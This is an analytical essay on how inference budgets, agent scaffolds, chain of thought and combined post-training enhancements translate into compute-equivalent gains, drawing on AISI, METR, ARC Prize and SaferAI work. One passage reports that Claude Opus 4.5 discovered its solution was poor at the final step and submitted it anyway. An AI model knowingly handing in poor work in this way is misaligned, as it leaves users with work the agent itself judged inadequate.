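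Agents can make use of much larger budgets. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that raising the limit for frontier models from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25 percent. About 8 percent of AISI's cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million.

The number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80 percent chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance of completing tasks that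 take about 14 hours.

The budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. Newer models gained more from extra tokens, so AISI's trend for models from the past year was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise finds that as models advance, a fixed budget can understate their abilities by more. It recommends comparing model generations at the same budgets, over a wide range of compute.

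### Where the curves flatten

On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual budget. The institute attributes the difference to feedback. An agent can run its code or try an attack and learn whether it worked, but has no similar way to check medical advice.

AlphaCode's performance depended heavily on how it selected programs to submit. Without the example tests, generating more programs did not increase the share of problems solved, because the system had no way to choose the good ones. Even with the tests and the grouping step, its ten submissions solved far fewer problems than perfect selection would have.

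If the checker is unreliable, more computation during use can even lower accuracy. Snell and colleagues searched for solutions using a model that scored each step. Searching step by step did better than writing complete solutions and choosing the best when the computing budget was small, but often did worse when it was large. On easy questions, accuracy fell as the search grew. The search had found solutions that the model scored too highly, some padded with repetitive steps and others only one or two steps long. When the same researchers had a model revise its answers repeatedly, it turned about 38 percent of its correct answers into wrong ones, so they needed a way to choose among the revisions too.

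Returns also diminish when attempts are too similar. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 mathematics problems that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had failed 128 times. Another 128 attempts solved 19.0 percent of them. They then trained a smaller model to suggest ideas for each problem and divided the large model's 128 attempts among the suggestions. Without further training, the large model solved 39.2 percent.

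A better search method can therefore change how much training computation a given amount of computation during use can replace, even when the same model writes the answers. However, these percentages count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, so a user would need a reliable checker to get the same benefit. They also leave out the computation for training and running the smaller model.

### When the larger training run becomes cheaper

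The exchange rate gives the computation per answer, but total computation also depends on the number of answers. Take a compute-optimal model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP that uses $10^{15}$ FLOP per query, enough for about 1,700 tokens. Suppose a developer can improve its performance by the same amount in two ways. In option A, the developer keeps the model and uses ten times as much computation per query. In option B, the developer trains a new model with ten times as much computation. The new model is about 3.2 times larger, so each query uses 3.2 times the original computation.

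After $Q$ queries, the totals are

$$\text{A: } 10^{25} + 10^{16}\,Q \qquad \text{B: } 10^{26} + 3.2 \times 10^{15}\,Q$$

Option B uses an extra $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in training and saves about $6.8 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per query, so it breaks even after about 13 billion queries.

| Queries | Total for A (FLOP) | Total for B (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ |
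| 1 billion | $2.0 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 13 billion | $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 100 billion | $1.0 \times 10^{27}$ | $4.2 \times 10^{26}$ |

A service with 300 million queries a day would pass the break-even point in about six weeks. For a few thousand queries, option A uses a tenth as much compute in total. Option A has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, the same improvement option B gets from ten times the training compute, but either option can use much more total compute than the other, depending on the number of queries. A fixed stock of chips can also run fewer copies of the system at once under option A.

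More generally, suppose option A multiplies the compute per query by $k$ and option B multiplies training compute by $m$. With $q$ for the original compute per query, the break-even point is

$$Q = \frac{(m-1)\,C}{(k-\sqrt{m})\,q}$$

If $k$ is smaller than $\sqrt{m}$, extra inference takes less compute for any number of queries. If tokens increase 14-fold, as in the GPQA Diamond comparison, rather than the 10-fold assumed here, the break-even point drops to about 8 billion.

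The square root is only a guide. The larger gpt-oss model took 9 times as much compute to train as the smaller one but uses only 1.4 times as many parameters per token, because both models activate only part of their network for each token. Developers also make models smaller than is compute-optimal to save compute on queries. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the ratio of models' actual size to their compute-optimal size has roughly halved every 15 months.

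### A gain that depends on the budget

A compute-equivalent gain from extra inference is a function of the budget, not a fixed property of a technique. If one counts tokens and the exchange rate is constant, using $k$ times as many tokens has a gain of

$$k^{1/\varepsilon}$$

At a rate of 1.2, using ten times the tokens gives a gain of about 7, 100 times gives 46, and 1,000 times gives 316, unless the curve flattens first. All three gains are for the same model and method. A single figure is only meaningful with its benchmark, starting budget and final budget, for example "a gain of 10 on GPQA Diamond from raising 111,300 tokens to 1.6 million".

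Which tokens are counted also matters. An agent rereads much of its earlier work at each step, and a stored copy lets it do this with less computation than reading new text. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which gives agents budgets of 100 million tokens, includes the reread text in the total and argues that this shifts the curve sideways on a logarithmic scale without changing its shape. But a break-even calculation uses absolute amounts, so it would be wrong if it assumed that every token in such a total took the same amount of computation.

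### Dollars as a common unit

In July 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI agents, proposed a common unit that does include the cost of use. The idea builds on METR's earlier *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, which compared agents with human experts on machine-learning research problems. The agents, which ran on models from 2024, did better than the humans when both had 2 hours but worse when both had 8, so the two performed equally somewhere in between. The new measure, the expenditure horizon, is the budget in dollars at which an agent and a human would make the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money.

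METR estimated the expenditure horizon on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that people need about 16 hours to cut the training time by 1 percent, at a cost of roughly \$2,500. It then gave six models up to \$10,000 each, including the cost of chips for experiments, and repeated the measurements to remove improvements that were only noise. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The horizon was about \$2,300 for GPT-5.5 and \$3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8.

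The expenditure horizon avoids several weaknesses of the compute-equivalent gain. It doesn't require a baseline curve for plain models or an estimate of a company's training compute. It adds up tokens, experiments and labour in money, the unit a laboratory uses when choosing between hiring a researcher and running an agent. It also works with continuous scores, which carry more information than a pass or a fail.

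Its main weakness is the estimate of human cost. If a 1 percent improvement costs \$1,000 of human labour instead of \$2,500, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 falls from \$3,300 to \$120, and GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead of it at \$160. If the improvement costs \$10,000, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.8 rises to \$14,400. The quality of the improvements is another problem. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for only about 60 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's.

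Cheaper tokens would also lengthen an agent's horizon, even if the agent itself stayed the same. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one collection of benchmarks has fallen about 73-fold a year. The effect of token prices was probably small in METR's runs because most of the money went on experiments. If an agent becomes better value than a human at every budget, the curves no longer cross and the horizon doesn't exist.

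The measure also compares agents working alone with humans working alone, though many researchers now work with agents. It applies only to tasks with a score to improve, and METR has estimated it for only one such task. A researcher could measure the horizon with and without an enhancement to see what the enhancement is worth in dollars, but would still need a baseline curve to find how much more pretraining would have had the same effect.

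## Agent scaffolds and tasks the bare model cannot do

The agents whose work METR priced in dollars were models running inside scaffolds. A model only writes text. To let it act, the scaffold sends it a description of the task and a list of commands it may use. The model writes a command, for example to open a web page or run a few lines of Python. The scaffold extracts the command from the text, runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back for the model to write its next command. This continues until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

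Researchers call this simple loop ReAct. Some scaffolds do more between actions. In Triframe, which METR developed, one copy of the model first suggests a strategy, several copies then propose actions, and others compare the proposals. The scaffold executes only the highest-rated action.

### When the baseline is zero at every scale

Davidson and colleagues describe a chemistry agent built from several instances of GPT-4. Given a one-line request to synthesise ibuprofen, the agent could search the web, work out a procedure and write code for a liquid-handling laboratory robot. A bare model can describe the procedure but can't move any liquid, so it scores zero on a test that requires the finished substance. A bare model trained with a million times the compute also scores zero. Because $f(C) = 0$ for every $C$, no $C'$ gives $f(C') = p^*$, so the gain is undefined.

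The gain grows without limit as a baseline flattens, but calling it infinite instead would give an agent that succeeds in 1 percent of attempts the same gain as one that succeeds in 90 percent. Davidson and colleagues give no figure for the chemistry agent or for most of the other agents they survey.

In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Lifland, Becker and Campos illustrate the problem by comparing GPT-4 with internet access to GPT-6, then a hypothetical model, without it. They thought it would probably be very hard to get GPT-6 to do better on tasks that require acting online. Some of these tasks are impossible for it, such as ordering a spare part from a shop's website, however much training it has had. If the task is only to find out who won an election in 1987, GPT-6 may have learned the answer in training, in which case the gain from internet access is finite.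 For an election held after its training data ends, it can only guess.

The bare model scores zero on the shopping task because it has no access to a browser, so the score doesn't measure its ability. If a person carried out GPT-6's instructions in a browser and reported what appeared, GPT-6 would probably do better than GPT-4, but that person would be serving as the scaffold.

Davidson and colleagues suggest two ways around the problem. Researchers could look for tasks that a bare model and an agent can both attempt, such as writing a short function. Such tasks exist in only a few domains, and they leave out most of what people build agents to do. Researchers could also compare two scaffolds on the same agent tasks. If a model trained with compute $C$ scores $g_0(C)$ in a basic loop and $g_1(C)$ in a better scaffold, the gain from the better scaffold is

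$$\frac{g_0^{-1}(g_1(C))}{C}$$

A scaffold's compute-equivalent gain over a basic agent loop is well defined if larger models do better in the basic loop and some model in that loop could match the score achieved with the scaffold. This gain excludes whatever the basic loop contributed, which may be the largest part of the total gain from scaffolding.

### Tree search on two benchmarks

LATS, the tree-search scaffold, has been the main source of numbers for the first approach. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. For each problem, the model writes a few tests of its own and five candidate programs. The scaffold runs the programs and values each by the share of the tests it passes. It then chooses a candidate to develop further and asks the model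 for five new versions, showing it the test results. To choose, it starts at the top of the tree of candidates and at each level takes the candidate $s$ with the highest

$$V(s) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

Here $V(s)$ is the average value found so far at $s$ and below it, $N(s)$ and $N(p)$ are the numbers of visits to $s$ and to its parent $p$, and $w$ is a weight. The first term favours candidates with high average values, and the second favours those the search has rarely visited. After eight rounds, the scaffold submits the program with the highest value.

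GPT-3.5 with LATS solved 83.8 percent of the problems, and GPT-4 without it solved 80.1 percent. Davidson and colleagues assume that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train, which implies a compute-equivalent gain above 10. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, and the scores differ by only 3.7 points. Lifland and colleagues found four published scores for plain GPT-4, ranging from 67 to 87 percent. The highest is above the score for GPT-3.5 with LATS, so using it would remove the lower bound on the gain. GPT-4 with the same search scored 92.7 percent.

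Some of the gain probably comes from making many attempts. Lifland and colleagues count 168 model calls per problem, about twice Davidson and colleagues' estimate, and Zhou and colleagues told them that 168 sounded right. A 2022 OpenAI coding model solved 47 percent of HumanEval with one attempt, 75 percent with ten and 92 percent with 100, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. LATS can't always tell which program is correct, but running the tests helps it choose.

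The estimate for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, is much larger and much weaker. GPT-3.5 in a simple loop with a Wikipedia search tool answered 32 percent of the questions correctly. With LATS, reasoning from memory first and using the search tool if that failed, it answered 71 percent. Plain GPT-4 and plain GPT-3.5 were 15 points apart on this benchmark, so Davidson and colleagues took 15 points as the value of ten times the compute:

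$$10^{39/15} \approx 400$$

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is again based on a line through only two points. The slope also comes from models without the loop, while the starting score of 32 comes from a model with it. Lifland and colleagues use the same slope but count the improvement as 49 points, which gives an estimate of about 1,800.

The test also gave the system an unusual amount of help. After each answer, the environment told the system whether it was right, and the system could make up to 50 attempts. Under these conditions, a version of LATS that never consulted Wikipedia scored 62 percent. In the simple loop, the search tool did not improve on the 32 percent that GPT-3.5 scored from memory. LATS did more than retry, since repeating the simple loop and taking the best result gave only 38 percent. But a user with a real question has no one to confirm each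 guess, so the gain of 400 applies to a situation that seldom occurs outside a benchmark.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4 agents

In March 2024, METR measured how much post-training and scaffolding each contributed to performance on 195 tasks that require action, grouped into 12 families. Agents had to repair faulty servers, build small web services, work out the rules of an online game and copy it, fine-tune an image classifier, and answer difficult science questions using a browser. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60 percent of the weight. The agents could not submit several answers and learn which was right, which ruled out LATS. Each agent had 500,000 tokens per task, by which point scores had levelled off.

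METR first tested different models in the same scaffold, a basic loop whose only tools ran Python and command-line instructions. The raw pretrained GPT-4, with an example of agent behaviour in its prompt, completed 5 percent of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, completed 30 percent.

METR then kept that version of GPT-4 and improved the scaffold in three stages. It switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools. It added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. Finally, it had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second copy, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, to choose among them. The success rate rose from 30 to 38 percent, but both figures have a margin of about 6 points and the difference is not statistically significant. Two well-known open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably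 worse than METR's basic loop with the same model.

METR also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo in its most elaborate scaffold. Replacing it with GPT-4 improved performance by about as much as OpenAI's post-training had. This makes a rough conversion possible. If GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5 Turbo, then 25 points are worth a factor of 10. The post-training has a gain of about 10, and METR's own improvements have a gain of

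$$10^{8/25} \approx 2$$

The two models differ in more than compute, and the data are consistent with a scaffold gain of 1. Still, the comparison is close to the one between scaffolds that Davidson and colleagues recommended, and it gives a gain far below 400.

METR gives reasons why its numbers could be wrong in either direction. It spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so the 5 percent may be too low, which would overstate the effect of post-training. It kept some task families only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo succeeded at least once, which can exaggerate differences among agents of similar ability. The effect of post-training could also be understated, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and left out obvious techniques such as training the model on human demonstrations. METR expected that considerable room for improvement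 remained.

### Commercial coding agents against simple loops

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had put much more work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. Both give the model long instructions, to-do lists and better tools for editing files, and Claude Code can also start additional copies of the model to search through a program or plan the next steps. In February 2026, METR tested whether these scaffolds outperformed its default ones. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person.

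METR found no significant difference in time horizon between Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and the same model in ReAct, or between GPT-5 in Codex and GPT-5 in Triframe. To see how much the results depended on chance, it redrew them at random many times and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7 percent of the redraws, and Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5 percent.

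The transcripts suggest that one reason may be that both products are made mainly for people who check on the agent as it works, whereas METR ran its tasks without a user. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code discovered at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the time horizon. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a model made for Codex, but doubted that using it would more than double the result. The best scaffold also seems to depend on the model. In preliminary runs, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe.

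### A scaffold that preserves the model's reasoning

Results are very different on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions, in which the agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) compares two scaffolds, which the organisation calls harnesses. In the standard harness, the model can carry forward notes that it selects. The adapted harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it gets long.

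| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapted score | Standard cost | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about \$48,000 | about \$19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about \$41,000 | about \$19,000 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about \$37,000 | about \$18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about \$26,000 | about \$17,000 |

More reasoning helped a lot in the standard harness and hardly at all in the adapted one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 percent in the adapted harness even with reasoning effort set to none. Plausibly, the model in the standard harness has to work out again what it had already understood, and extra reasoning makes up for part of that loss. The token counts are consistent with this explanation, since the adapted runs used 49 percent fewer tokens on games solved in both harnesses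 at the same reasoning level.

The gap persisted in the next model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in November 2026, but only with the adapted harness (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). With the standard harness it scored 70.3 percent, according to an ARC Prize figure that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

Other models, including earlier ones, show the same effect. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), with the settings that preserve reasoning and condense the history turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.16 to 99.95 percent with an outside scaffold.

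These scores would be hard to convert into compute-equivalent gains even if OpenAI published its training compute. On a sigmoid baseline, the logarithm of the gain is proportional to the change in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Going from 62.7 to 98.6 percent changes the log-odds by 3.7, and going from 62.7 to 99.9 percent changes them by 6.4. If the first improvement were equivalent to multiplying training compute by 1,000, the second would be equivalent to multiplying it by more than 100,000, although the final scores differ by only 1.3 points. A sigmoid never reaches 0 or 100 percent, so the gain is undefined if the bare model always fails or the agent always succeeds.

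METR's results and the ARC-AGI-3 scores are compatible if a scaffold matters mainly when the simpler alternative does not give the model something the task requires. The standard harness discards reasoning that the model needs for its next move, while Claude Code and Codex add refinements for models that can already run commands and see the results. Extra components can be useless in the games too. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry, built around OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose best run had all of them switched off. This explanation is an inference, because the studies use different models and tasks and did not test it. If it is right, a scaffold can produce one very large gain by supplying what the model lacked, and further work on the scaffold will bring much less.

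### What written steps and tools add in theory

A bare model can't browse the web simply because no browser is connected to it. Other limits come from the design of the Transformer, which passes each token through a fixed number of layers. When the model has to answer immediately, it can therefore perform no more sequential operations for a very long question than for a short one.

Suppose a ball lies under one of five cups, and you must say where it ends up after a long list of swaps. A person would follow the ball one swap at a time. Earlier proofs, which *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on, show that a Transformer without intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Very shallow circuits that do nearly everything in parallel can solve these problems. Tracking the cups perfectly for lists of every length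 is outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹. Most computer scientists believe it is, but nobody had proved it when the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* appeared in August 2026.

If the model can write intermediate tokens, it can record the ball's position after each swap and read it back. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds to what the model can compute for an input of length $n$.

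| Intermediate steps | Problems a Transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to $\log n$ | At most those that need only logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to $n$ | All finite-state tracking, including the cups |
| Proportional to $n^2$ | Also whether a route exists between two points in a one-way network |
| Any polynomial in $n$ | Exactly those solvable in polynomial time |

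For the last three rows, researchers showed that a Transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, by writing one token for each step of the machine. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) reports a related result from Li and colleagues (2024), who proved that two layers are enough to compute any circuit of polynomial size if the model can write polynomially many steps.

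The proofs depend on idealisations. Merrill and Sabharwal let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text, and their positive results also assume a simplified form of attention and a slightly modified Transformer. The positive results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training would find them. The negative results rule out only perfect accuracy on inputs of unlimited length, so a model could still solve every case up to some length, or most cases beyond it.

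A larger model can therefore handle longer inputs if it has more layers, though how much longer depends on the problem. For the cups, the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of swaps, so doubling the layers could let a model track 10,000 swaps instead of 100. Other problems are more strictly serial. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes Li and colleagues' work as showing that written steps let a model with a fixed number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need layers in proportion to their length.

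For such problems, one can estimate what written steps are worth in pretraining. Suppose developers make models wider and deeper in the same proportion. The number of parameters then grows with the cube of the number of layers, and compute-optimal training compute grows with the square of the number of parameters. A problem with $k$ times as many serial steps needs $k$ times as many layers, and so

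$$k^6$$

times the training compute. Twice as many steps would take 64 times the compute, and ten times as many would take a million times. The gain is finite, unlike the gain from connecting a browser, but it has no single value because it grows with the length of the problem.

Looped Transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before producing a token, could avoid the limit without writing out intermediate steps. According to 2025 work cited in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), they can perform every deterministic computation that chain of thought makes possible, in the same number of rounds. So the model needs more sequential computation, and written text is only one way to provide it.

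The same theory helps distinguish between tools. A model that can write polynomially many steps can already solve every problem solvable in polynomial time, so a program interpreter that runs for polynomial time doesn't expand the set of problems it can solve. But the interpreter can greatly shorten the model's output. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would need a billion tokens for a calculation with a billion steps, while a program for that calculation might take ten lines. A browser or a laboratory robot returns information that is in neither the question nor the model's parameters. The theorems assume that the input contains everything needed to determine the answer, so they set no limit on how much that information can help.

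## Whether several gains multiply and whether they hold at larger scale

A current AI product may combine reasoning training, a scaffold, a browser and several attempts at each answer. If each of these multiplied the value of training compute by a fixed factor, whatever else the system contained, the combined gain would be the product of the factors. For example, a gain of 10 from reasoning training and a gain of 5 from tools would give a combined gain of 50.

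On a straight baseline with a slope of $b$ points per tenfold increase in compute, two enhancements that add $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ points have gains whose product is

$$10^{\Delta_1/b} \times 10^{\Delta_2/b} = 10^{(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)/b}$$

The gains therefore multiply exactly when the points add up. On a sigmoid baseline, the changes in log-odds have to add up instead.

### Why the points rarely add up

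Multiplying the gains of two methods can overstate their combined gain when both fix some of the same errors. Suppose a plain model solves 40 of 100 problems, and plain models solve 10 more for each tenfold increase in training compute. A calculator alone fixes 15 of the failures and a verifier alone also fixes 15, so each has a compute-equivalent gain of about 32, and the product is about 1,000. If 10 of those failures are the same, the two methods together fix only 20, and the combined gain is 100.

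The test may also leave too little room for improvement. Suppose a plain model scores 70 percent and each of two methods alone raises it to 85. If the gains multiply fully, using both methods should give a score of 100 percent on a straight baseline but only 93 percent on a sigmoid. A measured score of 93 percent would therefore fall short of full multiplication on the straight baseline but match it on the sigmoid.

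Methods also compete for inference compute, so under a fixed budget, using more of one leaves less for the others. For example, if a verifier chooses among 100 answers, each produced by a tree search with 168 model calls, generating the answers takes 16,800 calls, before counting the compute used for verification.

Debate between copies of a model is an example of this competition. The copies answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies of systems whose copies communicate. In 123 comparisons such a system beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared once the single model could also sample several answers. In one of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues (2025), single answers were right 67.0 percent of the time, and a debate among five copies raised this to 71.5 percent.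 A majority vote on the five opening answers, before any debate, scored 74.7 percent, so the improvement came from the extra samples and the debate lost some of it.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures with the same tools, prompts and compute. Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent solved more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Each agent in a team gets a smaller share of the tokens, and coordination uses some of them. The effect ranged from an 81 percent improvement on financial analysis, which divides into separate parts, to a 70 percent decline on step-by-step planning. The fitted model explains only about 37 percent of the variation, so the 45 percent figure is a tendency, not a sharp threshold. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026)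 tested the claim on customer-facing agents and found that the single agent did better at every capability level under a fixed simulated user, although the team's planner could not see the tool descriptions.

Methods combine better when they work on different parts of the problem. Fine-tuning can make each answer more likely to be right, while voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. *Better, Faster* (2026) reports that Qwen models did better on medical questions with both self-improvement training and a vote over five answers than with either alone.

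The best measurements of how far combined gains fall short of their product come from pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues replaced four components of a modern Transformer with older versions. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a combined gain of 3.55 times, but the measured gain was 1.33 times from fitted scaling curves and 2.7 times from individual training runs. Including the earlier change from LSTMs to Transformers raised the prediction to 21.7 times and the fitted result to 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare their method to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The old engine may do worse there than it did in a Model T, so the swap can exaggerate what the modern engine alone contributes.

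### The SaferAI estimate

In work for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks, Lifland and colleagues tried to combine all the gains from post-training. They wanted to know how much more capable a model could become as other people invented new enhancements after it was released or stolen.

They first adjusted each gain to an "average task", a hypothetical mean of the tasks that matter for forecasting risk. Their rough rule divides tasks into five groups, such as mathematics and coding, and counts one fifth of a gain for each group it helps. They took WebGPT's gain as 20 and assumed it helped two groups, which gives 8. This is a strange way to average multipliers, because a gain of 3 that helped only one group would count as 0.6, which is a loss. Averaging the logarithms, with no gain on the other three groups, would give WebGPT $20^{2/5}$, or about 3.3.

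They then combined the gains within each family, using guessed exponents to allow for overlap. Text retrieval, for example, had a gain of 2 but resembled web browsing, so they gave it an exponent of 0.2, which reduced its contribution to $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15. The combined gains were 169 for fine-tuning data, 161 for choosing among answers, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolds and 16 for tools.

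To combine the families, they sorted the totals from largest to smallest and raised them to falling powers of a constant $M$:

$$G_0 \times G_1^{M} \times G_2^{M^2} \times G_3^{M^3} \times G_4^{M^4}$$

The largest total counts in full, because the whole set should be worth at least as much as its best family. With their preferred value of 0.6, the calculation is

$$169 \times 161^{0.6} \times 45^{0.36} \times 44^{0.216} \times 16^{0.13} \approx 45{,}000$$

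| $M$ | Combined gain | Trend, in orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1,200 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | about 5,700 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | about 45,000 | 1 |
| 0.8 | about 2.4 million | 1.6 |
| 1 (plain multiplication) | about 860 million | not estimated |

Every row uses the same inputs, so the result depends mostly on a constant that nobody has measured. The inputs are also doubtful. Adding self-written coding puzzles raises the fine-tuning total from 30 to 134, although Lifland and colleagues gave that technique an exponent of zero, which should have left the total unchanged. With their stated exponents, the total is 38 instead of 169, and the combined gain at $M = 0.6$ falls to about 19,000.

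They chose 0.6 by judgement, and one surprising case led them to choose a higher value. They had expected LATS, the tree-search scaffold, to make the simple ReAct loop redundant. On HotpotQA they estimated a gain of 4 for ReAct, 400 for LATS and about 1,800 for the two together, slightly more than the 1,600 that multiplying would give. But the ReAct figure came from a different paper than the LATS scores. In the LATS experiments, ReAct alone added nothing, but adding it to LATS raised the score by 9 points. The combined gain there was therefore larger than the product of the separate gains, though only with feedback on every answer.

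The totals are hard to believe when applied to a real model. Even with a gain of 1,200, GPT-3 would match, on the average task, a plain model trained with about 19 times the compute that Lifland and colleagues assume for GPT-4. With a gain of 45,000, it would match one trained with about 700 times that compute.

Their trend of one order of magnitude a year has the same weakness, since the yearly factor ranges from 4 to 40 across the defensible values of $M$. Newer enhancements also tended to use more compute, so part of the trend reflects that extra compute. Lifland and colleagues ask readers not to take the number too seriously. They tentatively recommend tracking raw performance instead, especially over long periods, and running more experiments on combinations of enhancements, since they found surprisingly few. Raw scores can't be multiplied into a compute forecast, but scores on tests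 of dangerous abilities measure what risk assessors need to know.

### From small models to large ones

A forecast that multiplies in a gain also assumes that the gain stays the same as models grow. For pretraining, researchers can check this by fitting both curves. Gundlach and colleagues found that reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers. The compute saved by switching therefore grows in proportion to

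$$C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.28}$$

and almost doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The components added to Transformers since 2017 barely changed the exponent, so their gain is about the same at every size tested.

The improvements since LSTMs are worth a factor of 3,360 when extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute. Changes that help more at larger scale account for 88 percent of this on a logarithmic scale. The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and changing the difference between the exponents by 25 percent gives a total from 485 to about 36,000. Josephson (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI. Three improvements that work at any size had a combined gain of 3.5 on a small model, whereas Josephson puts the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 at large scale. Neither analysis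 covers post-training.

Chain-of-thought prompting was an early sign that post-training gains can also depend on model size. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) notes that it gave large models abilities in arithmetic and multi-step reasoning that smaller models lacked regardless of the prompt. In *TextReasoningBench*, long chains of thought raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy at classifying texts only from 80.4 to 80.7 percent, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 78.6 to 84.0 percent and Kimi-K2 from 80.1 to 85.6 percent. All three started with similar scores, so Qwen3-8B did not gain less because it had less room to improve. However, the models come from different developers, so differences other than size may have contributed.

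Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, varied size within one family. They had a large Qwen model answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of five sizes on either the reasoned or the direct answers. Treating the models trained on direct answers as the baseline and interpolating between sizes turns their scores into rough gains. (This assumes that Qwen's developer pretrained all five on the same amount of text.)

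| Parameters | Open-ended mathematics | Other open-ended tasks | General multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 2.2 | 3.7 | below 1 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| 3 billion | above 4.7 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 7 billion | above 2 | above 2 | above 2 |

The gains are given as lower bounds where the reasoning model beat every plain model, including the largest (14 billion parameters). A researcher who tested only the smallest model would conclude that reasoning data harms performance on multiple-choice questions. On the other open-ended tasks, the gain rises and then falls, so there is no general rule for extrapolating the gain even within one experiment.

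The reasoned answers were 5 to 20 times longer, so training on them took more compute. At equal fine-tuning compute, training a larger model on direct answers usually worked at least as well. Reasoning became competitive only on open-ended tasks, mainly in models with 7 billion parameters or more. The comparison excludes pretraining compute. That is reasonable for someone who starts from a free model, but not for a developer who has to pretrain the larger one.

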